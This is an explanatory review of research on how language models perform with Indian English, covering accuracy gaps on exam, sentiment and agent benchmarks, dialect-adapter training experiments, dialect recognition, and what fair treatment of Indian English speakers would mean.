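GPT-5.6 Terra answered 92.8 percent of the 400 original questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by 3.9 points on the Indian English versions, a statistically significant loss and the largest among the four varieties. The search program still usually included the right email among its five results. Averaged over the four varieties, the share of questions for which it did so fell by only 0.9 points, while accuracy fell by 3.0, so most of the loss came from how the model answered.

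Unlike Pan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues also tested neutral rewrites, in which a language model reworded each question in plain standard English in four ways. These rewrites changed the score by between −0.5 and +0.3 points, so rewording alone doesn't explain the loss on Indian English. A version with rearranged word order and systematic grammatical slips, modeled on no particular dialect, lowered the score by 1.8 points, which was not significant. The 3.9-point loss on Indian English therefore seems to be real, but it is too close to 1.8 to show that Indian grammar lowers scores more than other departures from standard grammar.

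The gap shows no sign of closing. It was one to four points in 2025 and 3.9 points in 2026, though the comparison is loose because the benchmarks are different. Measured as a relative increase in errors, the gap may even have grown. In the study by Pan and colleagues, Indian wording left Gemma 2B's error rate on MMLU about the same, raised Mistral 7B's by 5 percent and raised GPT-4o-mini's by 9 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate on the email questions went from 7.2 to 11.1 percent, an increase of more than half. As a model makes fewer errors, a steady loss of a few points accounts for a larger share of them.

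Chen and colleagues also ran two other models, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.6, on the email questions and one of the agent benchmarks. Testing four varieties on two benchmarks gave eight comparisons per model. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model, did significantly worse in six, GPT-5.4 mini in four and Kimi K2.6 in none. Counting significant results is a crude way to compare models because it ignores the size of the losses, but these counts don't support the idea that better models are less affected by dialect.

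This seems to be the only published test that gives a 2026 model the same tasks in American and Indian English, and its Indian English was generated by Multi-VALUE, not written by Indian writers. The researchers set the tool to apply its features as densely as possible and call the result a deliberate worst case.

The nearest comparison from another dialect is *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), which found that models as recent as GPT-5.5 still reason less well on problems written in African American English. The study did not measure accuracy on Indian English, but it found that American text converted to Indian English by rules usually takes slightly fewer tokens than the original, probably because the conversion drops articles. This weakens one explanation of the Indian gap, since losses on the converted text can't come from longer input.

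### Sentiment and sarcasm

If the cultural explanation is right, a gap should last in people's comments, which are often less explicit than exam questions. *BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) collected Google reviews and Reddit comments from Australia, India and Britain. It left out reviews of tourist attractions because visitors might have written them. It kept only two-star and four-star reviews because one-star and five-star reviews were too easy to classify.

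A native speaker from each country labeled the texts as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not. A second person labeled 50 texts from each country as a check. The labelers' agreement was slightly higher on the Indian texts than on the Australian ones for both tasks, so poor labels are unlikely to explain a low score on the Indian texts.

The team then fine-tuned nine models on each country's texts and tested them on others from the same country. Six of the nine were older and smaller models of the same type as BERT. The score is an F-score, which combines precision P (the share of texts given a label that deserve it) and recall R (the share of texts deserving the label that get it):

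F = 2PR / (P + R)

The researchers averaged the F-scores for the two possible labels. The table gives the result averaged over the nine models, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Sentiment of Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Sarcasm in Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The Indian English score is the lowest in every row. The gap is largest on the most straightforward task, deciding whether a review is favorable, and smallest on sarcasm, which is not what the cultural explanation predicts.

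Qwen2.5 72B, the largest of the nine models, distorts the first row. It averaged only 0.45 on the reviews across the three countries, about what a program would get by calling every review positive. It scored 0.82 on the Reddit comments, so something probably went wrong in its training on the reviews. But even if it scored zero on the Indian reviews, the other eight models can have averaged at most about 0.72 on them. The Indian reviews were also shorter, averaging 44 words, against 64 for the Australian reviews and 72 for the British.

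The sarcasm row is harder to read because sarcasm makes up 42 percent of the Australian comments, 22 percent of the British ones and 13 percent of the Indian ones. A coin flip would score 0.50 on the Australian set and 0.42 on the Indian one, and relative to those scores the models did about as well on Indian sarcasm as on Australian. But a program that never answered "sarcastic" would score 0.37 on the Australian set and 0.47 on the Indian one, and relative to those scores the models did far worse on Indian sarcasm. The 0.06 difference between the two countries isn't enough to tell which comparison is right.

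Srirag and colleagues also counted dialect features in texts that one model, Mistral, had misclassified. They found 97 in 90 Indian texts and 9 in 70 Australian texts. They take this as a sign that dialect makes the task harder, which may be true. But they did not count the features in texts that Mistral classified correctly, and Indian texts would contain more Indian features either way.

*BESSTIE* has no American texts, so it can't measure a gap between American and Indian English. Its British and Australian scores are the closest substitutes. *DiaLLM* (2026), a study of how to adapt models to English dialects, describes *BESSTIE* as the only existing benchmark specific to British, Indian and Australian English. Singh and colleagues had to take the American comparison for their sarcasm explanations from a separate dataset, FLUTE. Part of the large difference they found, 4.70 against 2.62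 out of 5, may therefore reflect how the datasets differ.

The gap in implied meaning has therefore been shown to persist only in models up to about early 2025, because neither test has been run on newer ones. Indirect evidence suggests that newer models still have trouble with what people leave unsaid. When Chen and colleagues reworded requests in standard English as hints, describing a need without asking for anything, GPT-5.6 Terra did worse on all three benchmarks. If a model this capable misses hints in American English, it probably also misses some that depend on knowing India.

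### Requests to an AI agent

The other two benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used test agents, which act for a user by calling tools. These tools are functions that send an email, set an alarm or change a calendar. ToolTalk has 50 conversations of about four user turns each, and the agent succeeds only if it makes every required call and takes no wrong action. WorkBench has 90 office email tasks, and the agent succeeds only if the mailbox and other records end up exactly as they should.

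The table gives GPT-5.6 Terra's scores on the original requests in percent and the change in points for each kind of rewording.

| Request | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Indian English | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Singaporean English | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Shorter, in standard English | −9.0 | +4.1 |
| Formal, in standard English | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Hinted, in standard English | −22.4 | −10.7 |

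The loss on Indian English is large and statistically significant on ToolTalk but not significant on WorkBench. ToolTalk has only 50 conversations, so its 14.7-point loss amounts to about seven of them. Shortening the requests also lowered the ToolTalk score by 9 points, so some of the loss there may come from rewording in general rather than from Indian English.

Formal wording did more consistent harm than Indian grammar. On WorkBench, the agent made no tool call for 12.2 percent of formal requests, compared with 0.4 percent of the originals. This could matter in India, where business letters tend to be formal, but nobody has checked whether Indians also write formally to AI agents. If they do, a test that changes only grammar would miss a larger problem.

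These tasks are also short. In ToolTalk, the test program restores the correct history before each turn, so a mistake in one turn can't affect the next. Agents now take on work with hundreds of steps, where a small difference could grow. If an agent got each step right 99 percent of the time for an American user and 98 percent for an Indian user, it would finish 50 steps without a mistake 61 percent of the time for the American and 36 percent for the Indian.

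That calculation assumes the user's English affects every step, which is doubtful. In a long coding task, the user may write one paragraph at the start, and everything the agent reads afterward is code, error messages and documentation. The dialect would then matter only when the agent works out what the user wants. A misreading could waste hours of work, or the agent could catch it by asking a question. Testing this would require giving an agent the same long tasks with opening requests from Indian and American users, and recording how often it completed the task the user intended.

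## Does training on Indian English close the gap?

If language models do worse with Indian English because they have read too little of it, training them on more of it should help. This is the most direct test of the data explanation, because researchers can change the training data and keep the evaluation the same. Since 2023 several teams have trained small open models on dialects of English, including Indian English. The models became much better at recognizing Indian English and learned to write a version of it. Their understanding of it improved less, and in the one experiment that compared Indian with American training data, the American data helped slightly more.

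### How an adapter works

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model, which takes a lot of memory and can damage skills the model already has. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while keeping the original ones fixed. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It changes the large tables of numbers, called matrices, that a model uses to transform its input. If W is one of these matrices, LoRA replaces it with

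W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain 65,536 numbers between them, 0.4 percent as many. Training changes only those.

An adapter this small is better at redirecting what a model can already do than at adding thousands of new facts. So if a small adapter closed the gap, the model probably already had most of the necessary knowledge.

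For *TADA* (2023), Held, Ziems and Yang trained an adapter to give a dialect sentence nearly the same internal representation as its Standard American version. They stacked it in front of a second adapter that had learned a task in American English, so one dialect adapter could serve many tasks. It made a model more robust on four dialect versions of GLUE, a collection of general language tests. In *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023), Xiao, Held and colleagues trained a network that uses linguists' knowledge of dialects to produce adapters, including for dialects it has not trained on. Maheshwari and colleagues, in a 2026 study that *DiaLLM* cites, combined LoRA with a mixture of experts for classification. A mixture of experts sends each input to one or more specialized parts of a model.

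### LoRDD: 31 Indian dialogues

Earlier dialect adapters learned mainly from text converted into dialect by rules. Srirag, Joshi and Eisenstein (2024), in *Predicting the Target Word of Game-playing Conversations using a Low-Rank Dialect Adapter*, trained their adapter, LoRDD, on real conversations instead. They returned to the word-guessing game, in which a model supplies the hidden last word of a dialogue, and tested LoRDD on two open models, Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 2 9B.

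LoRDD has two adapters. One learns the game from 62 American and 31 Indian dialogues. The other learns to represent Indian dialogues the way the model represents American ones. Its training data consists of pairs, each with one American and one Indian dialogue. If s is the similarity between the model's representations of the two, the loss is

- 1 − s, if both dialogues are about the same word
- max(0, s − 0.25), if they are about different words

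The adapter therefore moves an Indian description of a washing machine toward an American description of one and away from an American description of Justin Bieber.

The table gives accuracy on the 160 Indian test dialogues, averaged over the two models.

| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 31 Indian dialogues | 27.2 |
| 31 Indian dialogues, with the dialect adapter | 26.0 |
| 25 Indian dialogues with the dialect removed | 25.6 |
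| 57 American dialogues with Indian grammar added | 27.2 |
| 62 American dialogues | 30.3 |
| Indian and American dialogues | 32.2 |
| Indian and American dialogues, with the dialect adapter (LoRDD) | 35.7 |

Models trained and tested on American dialogues scored 44.8 percent. LoRDD therefore cut the gap from 17.6 points to 9.1, or by about half. The 25 percent gap reported in the abstract is the remaining gap as a share of the Indian English score. On the same scale, the original gap was 64.7 percent.

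Most of the improvement came from American data. Adding the American dialogues to the Indian ones raised accuracy by 5.0 points, and the dialect adapter raised it by another 3.5. Without the American dialogues, the adapter lowered accuracy slightly. Training on American dialogues alone also beat training on Indian dialogues alone, probably because there were twice as many of them and the models needed more training on the game.

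More training would presumably help with American dialogues too. The American score of 44.8 comes from models trained on 62 dialogues without a second adapter, while LoRDD trained on 93 dialogues and used a second adapter. With the same additions, the American models might have scored higher, leaving a gap larger than 9.1 points.

The dialect adapter's own contribution is hard to interpret. Only 11 of its 144 training pairs were about the same word, so it was mostly trained to tell unrelated dialogues apart. Its 3.5-point gain is also only five or six dialogues per model. Still, Srirag and colleagues found that pairs that included machine-altered dialogues added at most 1 point, even though more of those pairs matched. This is modest evidence for training on real speech.

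The study also includes the Nigerian games that the original word-guessing test left out. Nigeria has far fewer web pages than India, which would predict lower scores on its games, but the models did better on them. Models trained only on American dialogues scored 44.8 percent on American games, 36.1 on Nigerian games and 30.3 on Indian games. The difference between the Nigerian and Indian scores is within the margin of error, and the Nigerian games may have been easier.

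### DiaLLM: real English from 18 countries and regions

The 31 dialogues came from a game and could teach a model little about India. For *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues used far more text, continuing the pretraining of three open models (Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B) on the International Corpus of English. After cleaning, the corpus had 19.9 million tokens from 18 varieties, of which 1.57 million, or 8 percent, were Indian English.

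They then fine-tuned each model on ordinary instructions and good answers to restore its ability to follow requests. The table gives the scores at each stage. The sentiment and sarcasm tests come from *BESSTIE*, the set of Indian, British and Australian reviews and comments. The last test for each model is GLUE in African American English.

| Model | Test | Before | After the corpus | After fine-tuning |
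|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Sentiment | 86.1 | 89.9 | 90.2 |
| | Sarcasm | 37.5 | 42.8 | 41.5 |
| | GLUE | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| | GLUE, African American English | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sentiment | 87.1 | 87.3 | 84.7 |
| | Sarcasm | 38.3 | 34.9 | 38.4 |
| | GLUE | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 |
| | GLUE, African American English | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Sentiment | 85.2 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
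| | Sarcasm | 34.4 | 12.5 | 25.8 |
| | GLUE | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| | GLUE, African American English | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 |

Qwen improved on both dialect tasks after training on the corpus. Llama stayed about the same on sentiment and got worse on sarcasm, and Gemma got worse on both. All three lost 6 to 12 points on GLUE. Fine-tuning recovered about half of the loss for Qwen and Llama, but almost none of it for Gemma.

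These scores combine texts from three countries, so Qwen's gain on sentiment could have come from the Australian reviews. There was also no control model trained on 20 million tokens of American conversation and prose, so the dialects in the corpus may not have caused the gain.

The two versions of GLUE are the study's closest thing to a matched test of standard English and a dialect. Before the extra training, Qwen scored 12.3 points lower on the African American English version than on the original. After training on the corpus, the gap was 8.8 points, and it shrank for Llama and Gemma too. But all three models got worse on both versions, and the gap narrowed because their standard English scores fell further.

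Qwen's result after fine-tuning is more encouraging but stranger. Its score on the African American English version rose to 65.6, slightly above its score on the original. The corpus's 18 varieties don't include African American English, so the gain didn't come from exposure to that dialect.

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a similar experiment on Québec French, found the same mix of gains and losses. It reports that the kind of text mattered more than the amount. In CroissantLLM, the model that gained most, literary text produced most of the improvement. The average scores did not show large changes in opposite directions, including losses in reading comprehension, so a team that reported only one average for Indian English could miss such losses.

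### Training a model to write Indian English

Painter and colleagues also tried to make the models write in a particular dialect. For Indian English, they used Multi-VALUE to rewrite the good answers in their fine-tuning data, which gave them about 18,400 pairs of answers. They then fine-tuned a copy of each model on the rewritten versions. They did the same for Australian and Northern British English.

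They then compared three methods of preference training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the pairs and trains the model to prefer the dialect answer to the standard one. The other two methods, GRPO and GSPO, have the model write four answers to each prompt, score them, and make the better-scoring ones more likely. The score was

R = 0.8 × D + 0.1 × M₁ + 0.1 × M₂

M₁ and M₂ measure how well the answer keeps the original meaning, and D measures dialect. A classifier estimates the probability that each listed feature is present, with 38 features for Indian English, and D is the logarithm of one plus the sum of those probabilities. The classifier was trained to detect these features on Multi-VALUE's output, so a high D means the answer resembles text from that program.

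Preference training barely changed most benchmark scores. When the models trained on all three dialects together, Qwen's sentiment score stayed at 90.1 or 90.2 under all three methods. The largest exceptions were on a set of hard reasoning puzzles, where DPO raised Qwen's score from 53.7 to 74.2 and GRPO lowered Llama's from 45.6 to 30.7. DPO also lowered Gemma's score from 26.4 to 13.7 on a test of distinguishing British and American English, but raised its sarcasm score from 25.8 to 34.2. No method consistently helped or hurt all three models.

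The models' writing changed more. GRPO produced the highest D in all three models, but an independent count found that it gave Qwen's answers the fewest dialect markers, 0.87 per 1,000 tokens compared with 2.34 before preference training. A separate classifier, trained on *BESSTIE* texts, labeled 19 of 25 Qwen answers as Indian after DPO and 9 of 25 after GRPO. The method that pushed hardest toward the listed features therefore did not produce the most recognizable Indian English, a common failure when a model optimizes a measure that only approximates what its developers want.

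Two people familiar with Indian English compared how ordinary and dialect-trained Llama models answered 25 casual prompts, such as what to eat after a rough day. Leaving out ties, they judged the dialect-trained model's answer closer to how an Indian speaker might reply 84 percent of the time. When they had to choose among the three preference methods, they picked DPO half the time.

The published figures for agreement between the judges cast doubt on these results. For the first comparison, the published agreement between the two Indian judges is 28 percent of prompts. That figure can't be right, because if the dialect model received 36 of the 50 votes, both judges must have chosen it on at least 11 of the 25 prompts, or 44 percent. Perhaps someone compared the positions of the answers on the screen instead of the answers themselves. For the choice among three methods, the published agreement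 is 12 percent, while random choices would give about 33 percent. Either the judges disagreed strongly about what sounds Indian, or this figure is wrong too.

The models also probably did not learn Indian English as Indians use it. One Indian-trained Gemma model answered a question about people who are always late with "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating". Across the models, the most common markers in Indian answers were progressives like this one and plurals such as *informations*. Such progressives are rare in real Indian speech, but Multi-VALUE adds them freely. The judges could easily have recognized such an answer as Indian without thinking anyone should talk that way.

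Training on the International Corpus of English, which contains real Indian speech and writing, added almost no Indian features to the models' answers. Nearly all the Indian features came from training on Multi-VALUE's rewrites. An assistant's style seems to come mainly from the answers it imitates in post-training, so a developer could add a lot of Indian text to pretraining and still have a model that writes American English.

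### Training a model to recognize Indian English

Oh and colleagues, who worked on dialect recognition, argue that a model has to know which dialect a person is using before it can interpret the message reliably. Their example is a British shopper who asks an AI agent for red pants, meaning underwear, and receives trousers. Indians, like Americans, usually mean trousers, so a model that mistook an Indian shopper for a British one would choose underwear instead.

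Models were asked to identify which of nine varieties of English a conversation was in. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, was right about 70 percent of the time, and Qwen3 8B about 32 percent. Always answering "British" would have been right between 26 and 37 percent of the time, depending on the length of the conversation, so Qwen was hardly using the dialect to choose its answers.

A second task gave the model a conversation and asked it to pick the reply in the right dialect. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on about 365,000 examples of the two tasks, and its accuracy on one-exchange conversations rose from about 30 percent to about 90 percent. On the reply task, its accuracy reached 47 percent with only 1.2 percent of the training examples and 93 percent with 10 percent of them.

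The test conversations came from the same pipeline as the training ones, though with different key words. A better test used real text from the International Corpus of English. The table gives the percentage of texts for which Qwen3 8B chose the correct variety from the nine.

| Text from | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| India | 44.1 | 89.7 |
| Nigeria | 27.3 | 55.3 |
| Philippines | 57.3 | 70.6 |
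| United States | 62.5 | 76.6 |
| Australia | 11.2 | 28.2 |
| Ireland | 31.2 | 29.2 |

The gain for Indian English is the largest, and it shows that training on machine-made dialogues can carry over to real Indian speech. But the researchers had removed every text without dialect markers, as well as texts whose place names or currencies revealed their origin. The 89.7 percent therefore applies to conversations with visible Indian features. A typical email from an Indian office would be much harder for a model to identify as Indian.

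The figure also doesn't show how often the trained model mislabeled other varieties of English as Indian. It didn't label everything Indian, though, since 64 percent of its mistakes were confusions between historically related varieties, such as labeling Irish English as Scottish.

Recognizing a dialect and responding to it were partly separate skills. Training Qwen to choose suitable replies also made it better at naming the dialect, by 16 to 20 points on one-exchange conversations. But training it only to name the dialect made it worse at choosing replies, by an average of 10.6 points. The model may have learned shortcuts, such as looking for one telltale word, that didn't help it compare nine similar replies.

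Oh and colleagues suggest that misidentifying dialects causes many of the errors that other researchers have found in question answering and reasoning. They measured only the naming and reply tasks, but they could test this by giving the original and the retrained Qwen the same exam questions in Indian English and seeing whether the one that recognizes the dialect gets more of them right.

### What training can reveal about the cause

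If a model improves after training on Indian English, that is weak evidence about what caused the gap, since extra training can help whatever the original weakness was. Comparing the results with those from training on the same amount of similar American text would isolate the effect of dialect. The LoRDD experiment came closest to this comparison. Training on American text gave slightly better results, but there was twice as much of it.

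The amounts of text are also small. The Indian part of the corpus in *DiaLLM* has 1.57 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the roughly 2.7 billion tokens of Indian web text in C4, if Indian pages there are of average length. For a model already trained on that much Indian text, the corpus adds little, though it does include transcribed conversation, which is rare on the web. Qwen's gain on sentiment might come from those conversations, but the losses in the other two models make it hard to credit the corpus with much.

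Srirag et al., Painter et al. and Oh et al. trained models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants' models have. Small models have more to learn, so training may help them more. They also have less spare capacity, which may be why they lost general skills so quickly. Both the gains and the losses may be different in a much larger model.

The strongest evidence for the data explanation is still the image generator that Zhou and colleagues retrained on dialect prompts, from which it learned Indian words it had not known. Language models like GPT-4 already knew most Indian vocabulary by 2024, so more examples would probably help them less.

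These experiments provide almost no evidence on the cultural explanation, because nobody tested what a model knew about India before and after training. A model could not have learned much about India from Oh and colleagues' dialogues, which began as American conversations. The researchers changed the vocabulary, spelling and grammar but kept the content, and they acknowledge that American cultural assumptions remain in the text. The Indian part of the International Corpus of English, by contrast, contains speech and writing by Indians about their own affairs.

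To explore this difference, researchers could train one copy of a model on American content in Indian wording and another on the same amount of real Indian conversation, then test both on the Indian word games and on questions about Indian customs. If only the second copy improved, that would mean the model had lacked knowledge of what Indians talk about. If both improved equally on the games, familiarity with the wording would be enough to explain the gain.

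## What would equal treatment of Indian English speakers mean?

Extra training has taught small models to recognize Indian English and to write an exaggerated version of it. Whether either change makes a model fairer to Indian users depends on what fairness means. It could mean that the model is as accurate for Indian users as for American ones, is as easy for them to use, replies to them as respectfully, or replies in their own variety of English. Few people would argue against equal accuracy, ease of use or respect, but researchers and users disagree about replies in dialect. There is a good case for a compromise where the model keeps an Indian user's spelling and vocabulary but imitates the grammar only on request.

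### Four standards and one cover letter

Suppose a graduate in Pune types, "I passed out of college in 2023. Please write a cover letter for a bank job." In Indian English, *passing out* of college means graduating from it, but an American might take it to mean fainting. The table shows what a researcher would measure under each standard and how a model could fall short on this request.

| Standard | What a researcher would measure | How a model could fall short |
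|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | Share of requests answered correctly in each dialect | The letter mentions a medical problem in 2023 |
| Equal effort | Messages and rewriting a user needs to get a correct answer | The letter is right, but only after the user explains "passed out" |
| Equal respect | Readers' ratings of the replies for condescension, stereotyping and similar faults | The letter is right, but the model adds a tip about improving the user's English |
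| Reply in the user's variety | How far the reply follows the user's spelling, words and grammar | The letter is right and the tone is polite, but the spelling is American |

A model can be accurate and quick but still disrespectful, for example if it writes a perfect letter and then criticizes the user's English. Politely asking what "passed out" means is respectful, but the user has to send an extra message.

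Researchers can estimate part of the effort from accuracy. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and one failure doesn't make the next more likely, a user needs 1/p messages on average. In the email test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra answered 92.8 percent of questions correctly in American English and 88.9 percent in a deliberately dense Indian English. Users would therefore need an average of 1.08 messages in American English and 1.12 in Indian English, a difference of about one message in every 21 requests. The calculation assumes that users notice every mistake, and a mistake they miss could harm them far more than having to send another message.

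Effort also includes what users do before they press send. If the graduate writes "graduated" because a chatbot once misread "passed out", the company's records will contain a standard sentence and a correct answer. A comparison of accuracy across real users would then show no gap, because the Indian users had already reworded their messages. To find this work, researchers have to ask people about it or watch them type.

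Human readers have to judge whether a reply is respectful, and people in different countries use rating scales differently. This makes it hard to compare Indian ratings of replies to Indian users with American ratings of replies to Americans. A safer method would have the same Indian readers rate replies to the Indian English and American English versions of a request, without knowing which version each reply answered.

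For replies in the user's variety, the best measure comes from Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*. They wrote each request both in a dialect and in standard English, and calculated each text's dialect density, the share of possible places where it uses the dialect's features. Then

convergence = (density of replies to dialect requests − density of replies to standard requests) / (density of dialect requests − density of standard requests)

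Suppose dialect requests use the features in 40 percent of possible places and standard requests use them in none, while replies to the dialect requests use them in 10 percent and replies to the standard requests in 2 percent. Convergence is the difference between the replies divided by the difference between the requests, here 8/40, or 0.2. A value of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ at all. Kou and colleagues ignored any run of four words that a model had copied from the request, so repeating the user's phrase doesn't count as adapting.

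### What people do to be understood

Holt and colleagues surveyed 78 speakers of South Asian English and 97 speakers of American English about their own experience, using Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They checked which English each person used by asking, for example, whether the person said *elevator* or *lift*. The respondents lived in the United States, and those in the South Asian group also spoke a language such as Hindi, Urdu or Telugu.

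| Response | South Asian English (%) | American English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled technology not understanding them | 75 | 63 |
| Named a written tool, such as ChatGPT or a search engine | 51 | 32 |
| Named a speech tool, such as Siri | 67 | 86 |

The last two rows cover only the 45 South Asian and 50 American respondents who named particular tools. The 51 and 32 percent represent about 23 and 16 people, or 29 and 16 percent of all respondents in each group. Holt and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant, but the 12-point gap in the first row and the 19-point gap in the second are each about as large as its margin of error. The survey suggests that South Asian speakers have more trouble with written tools, but it doesn't show how much more.

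The speech row is surprising, since one would expect accents to give South Asian speakers more trouble. Holt and colleagues argue that speech tools frustrate everyone, so failures with text stand out more to South Asian speakers. Someone who thinks first of a search engine may not list Siri.

Forty-six of the South Asian respondents also wrote comments. Of these, 43 percent mentioned trouble with particular words, 20 percent mentioned informal or dialect usage, and 18 percent mentioned switching between languages. The 43 percent probably overstates the trouble with Indian words, because Holt and colleagues sorted the comments by keywords that included "slang", "yo" and "trend", and the words respondents mentioned included *ain't* and *buggy*, a Southern American term for a shopping cart.

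The best evidence of extra effort comes from a small writing task. When respondents imagined writing to a machine, 28 percent dropped dialect features. One turned "My childhood experience is still remembered by me" into an active sentence that began with "I". An American editor might make the same change, and Americans also adjust their wording for machines. We would need to know how often American speakers do this before treating the 28 percent as extra work that falls on Indian English speakers.

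The respondents live in America and hear American English every day, so they have probably learned which of their words cause trouble. A student in Hyderabad who has never heard an American use "passed out" wouldn't know to avoid it, and so might rewrite less and be misunderstood more often. Most respondents who named a technology were thinking of customer service bots, search engines and translation programs, so the survey provides little evidence about today's assistants.

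### How ChatGPT answered letters from India

An assistant can understand a letter and still answer it badly. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to about 50 everyday messages in each of ten varieties of English. The Indian messages were personal letters from the International Corpus of English. Two reviewers counted ten typical features of each variety in the messages and in the replies.

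The Indian letters contained 73 of these features and the replies contained 12, or 16 percent. That was the highest share among the eight varieties other than standard American and British English, and for five of the eight it was 4 percent or less. The share was 78 percent for American English and 72 percent for British English.

This comparison exaggerates how much the model adapted to Americans. The list of American features includes grammar that all edited English shares, such as the *-s* in "that helps", so any standard reply would score well on it. The Indian features that the replies kept were mostly vocabulary, which models often just repeat from the user's message.

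Spelling gives a fairer comparison, because a model can write *colour* back to someone who wrote *colour* without any risk of caricature. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly did not match the writers' spelling. British spelling appeared in 59 percent of the Indian letters and American spelling in none. Of the replies, 9 percent had British spelling and 36 percent American, while the rest contained no word that would show the difference.

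Fleisig and colleagues then asked native speakers of each variety to rate the replies from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Compared with replies to American and British messages, replies to the other eight varieties scored 19 percent worse for stereotyping, 25 percent worse for demeaning content, 15 percent worse for condescension and 9 percent worse for comprehension. Replies to Indian English had some of the worst ratings for stereotyping and demeaning content, and were the most formal and least warm. They also seemed more condescending than replies to Americans, though Jamaican and Singaporean speakers reported the most condescension.

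These percentages make the differences in ratings sound larger than they are. On a five-point scale, an average of 2 that gets 19 percent worse becomes about 2.4. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by four of the same researchers, gives slightly different gaps for the study: 16 percent for stereotyping, 22 percent for demeaning content, 12 percent for condescension and 10 percent for comprehension.

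Dialect may not fully explain the gaps. The Indian messages were letters, while the American and British ones came from Reddit. A reply to a letter would probably be more formal in any dialect. Different people rated each variety, and most Prolific users live in Europe or North America, so many of the Indian raters probably lived abroad.

The models are also old. Fleisig and colleagues collected ordinary replies only from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they tested GPT-4 only with instructions to imitate the writer's style. Several generations of models have since replaced GPT-4, and no published study seems to have repeated the ratings with Indian readers and a 2026 model.

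Kou and colleagues came closest to repeating the earlier study. They gave 287 requests to ten series of open models, several other popular models and five deployed chatbots. The six dialects they tested include British, Australian and Singaporean English and Nigerian Pidgin, but not Indian English. They measured whether replies matched the user's dialect, not whether users found them respectful.

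The chatbots still answered mostly in standard English. Their convergence was at most 0.009 for African American English, 0.089 to 0.207 for British spelling, and 0.116 to 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin. The British spelling result is the most relevant to India, and it suggests that an Indian who writes *colour* often gets *color* back.

Post-training causes much of this. In OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published every training stage, convergence to British spelling fell from 0.171 after pretraining to 0.058 after preference training. In all ten series, preference training also favored replies that matched British or Australian spelling over replies that matched African American or Singaporean English, after adjusting for how likely each reply already was. It could favor or disfavor Indian English, which has British spelling but an informal grammar with low prestige. Testing Indian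 English would show whether the training responds to spelling or grammar.

### Should a model answer in Indian English?

The argument for answering in dialect starts with the fact that Americans get replies in their own variety of English without asking, while Indians do not. Smith and colleagues argue that this default strengthens the belief that standard English is the correct kind. If people also learn that writing in dialect gets them worse answers, they have a reason to stop using it with computers. A model that refuses to write in a user's variety when asked gives that user poorer service.

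Unrequested corrections can also offend. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models it tested were more likely to continue African American English text in standard English than in African American English. It also cites earlier research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful.

The nearest Indian evidence concerns people who mix Hindi and English. In *Do multilingual users prefer chat bots that code mix*, 91 bilingual people tried a chatbot that never mixed languages, one that always did, and one that hinted at mixing but did so fully only if the user did too. According to *A Survey of Code-switching* (2023), users preferred bots that could mix languages, especially those that followed the user's own pattern of mixing. But not everyone shares this preference. *User Perception of Code-Switching Dialog Systems* (2018), by Bawa, Choudhury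 and Bali, found three groups of users with different attitudes to such bots. Liking Hindi words in a reply also doesn't imply liking replies that leave out articles such as "a" and "the".

The main argument against imitating a user's dialect is that imitation easily becomes mockery. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to match the writer's style, ratings for stereotyping in the eight varieties rose by 10 percent and ratings for comprehension fell by 6 percent. GPT-4's imitations were rated 10 percent better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's for comprehension but 14 percent worse for stereotyping. One Singaporean rater called the exaggerated local English in a reply "slightly cringeworthy". Indian readers could easily react the same way to the *DiaLLM* models, which learned "I am understanding" from rule-based rewrites.

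Dialect also shows that a speaker belongs to a group. Indians associate local grammar with solidarity, but a chatbot that uses it isn't a member of the group. Smith and colleagues add that fluent imitation lets outsiders pose as members of a community, which would help scammers.

Users mostly prefer replies with fewer dialect features, though the preference is weaker in India. The Indian readers in the study by Oh and colleagues rarely chose the reply with more dialect features, but they *greatly* preferred the one with fewer in only 15 percent of cases, compared with 68 percent for Irish and Nigerian readers. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans and found that they wanted to choose when a model uses their dialect. They tended to prefer standard English in formal settings and were more open to dialect in casual ones. Indians may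 well feel the same way, since many keep local grammar for friends, but nobody has asked them.

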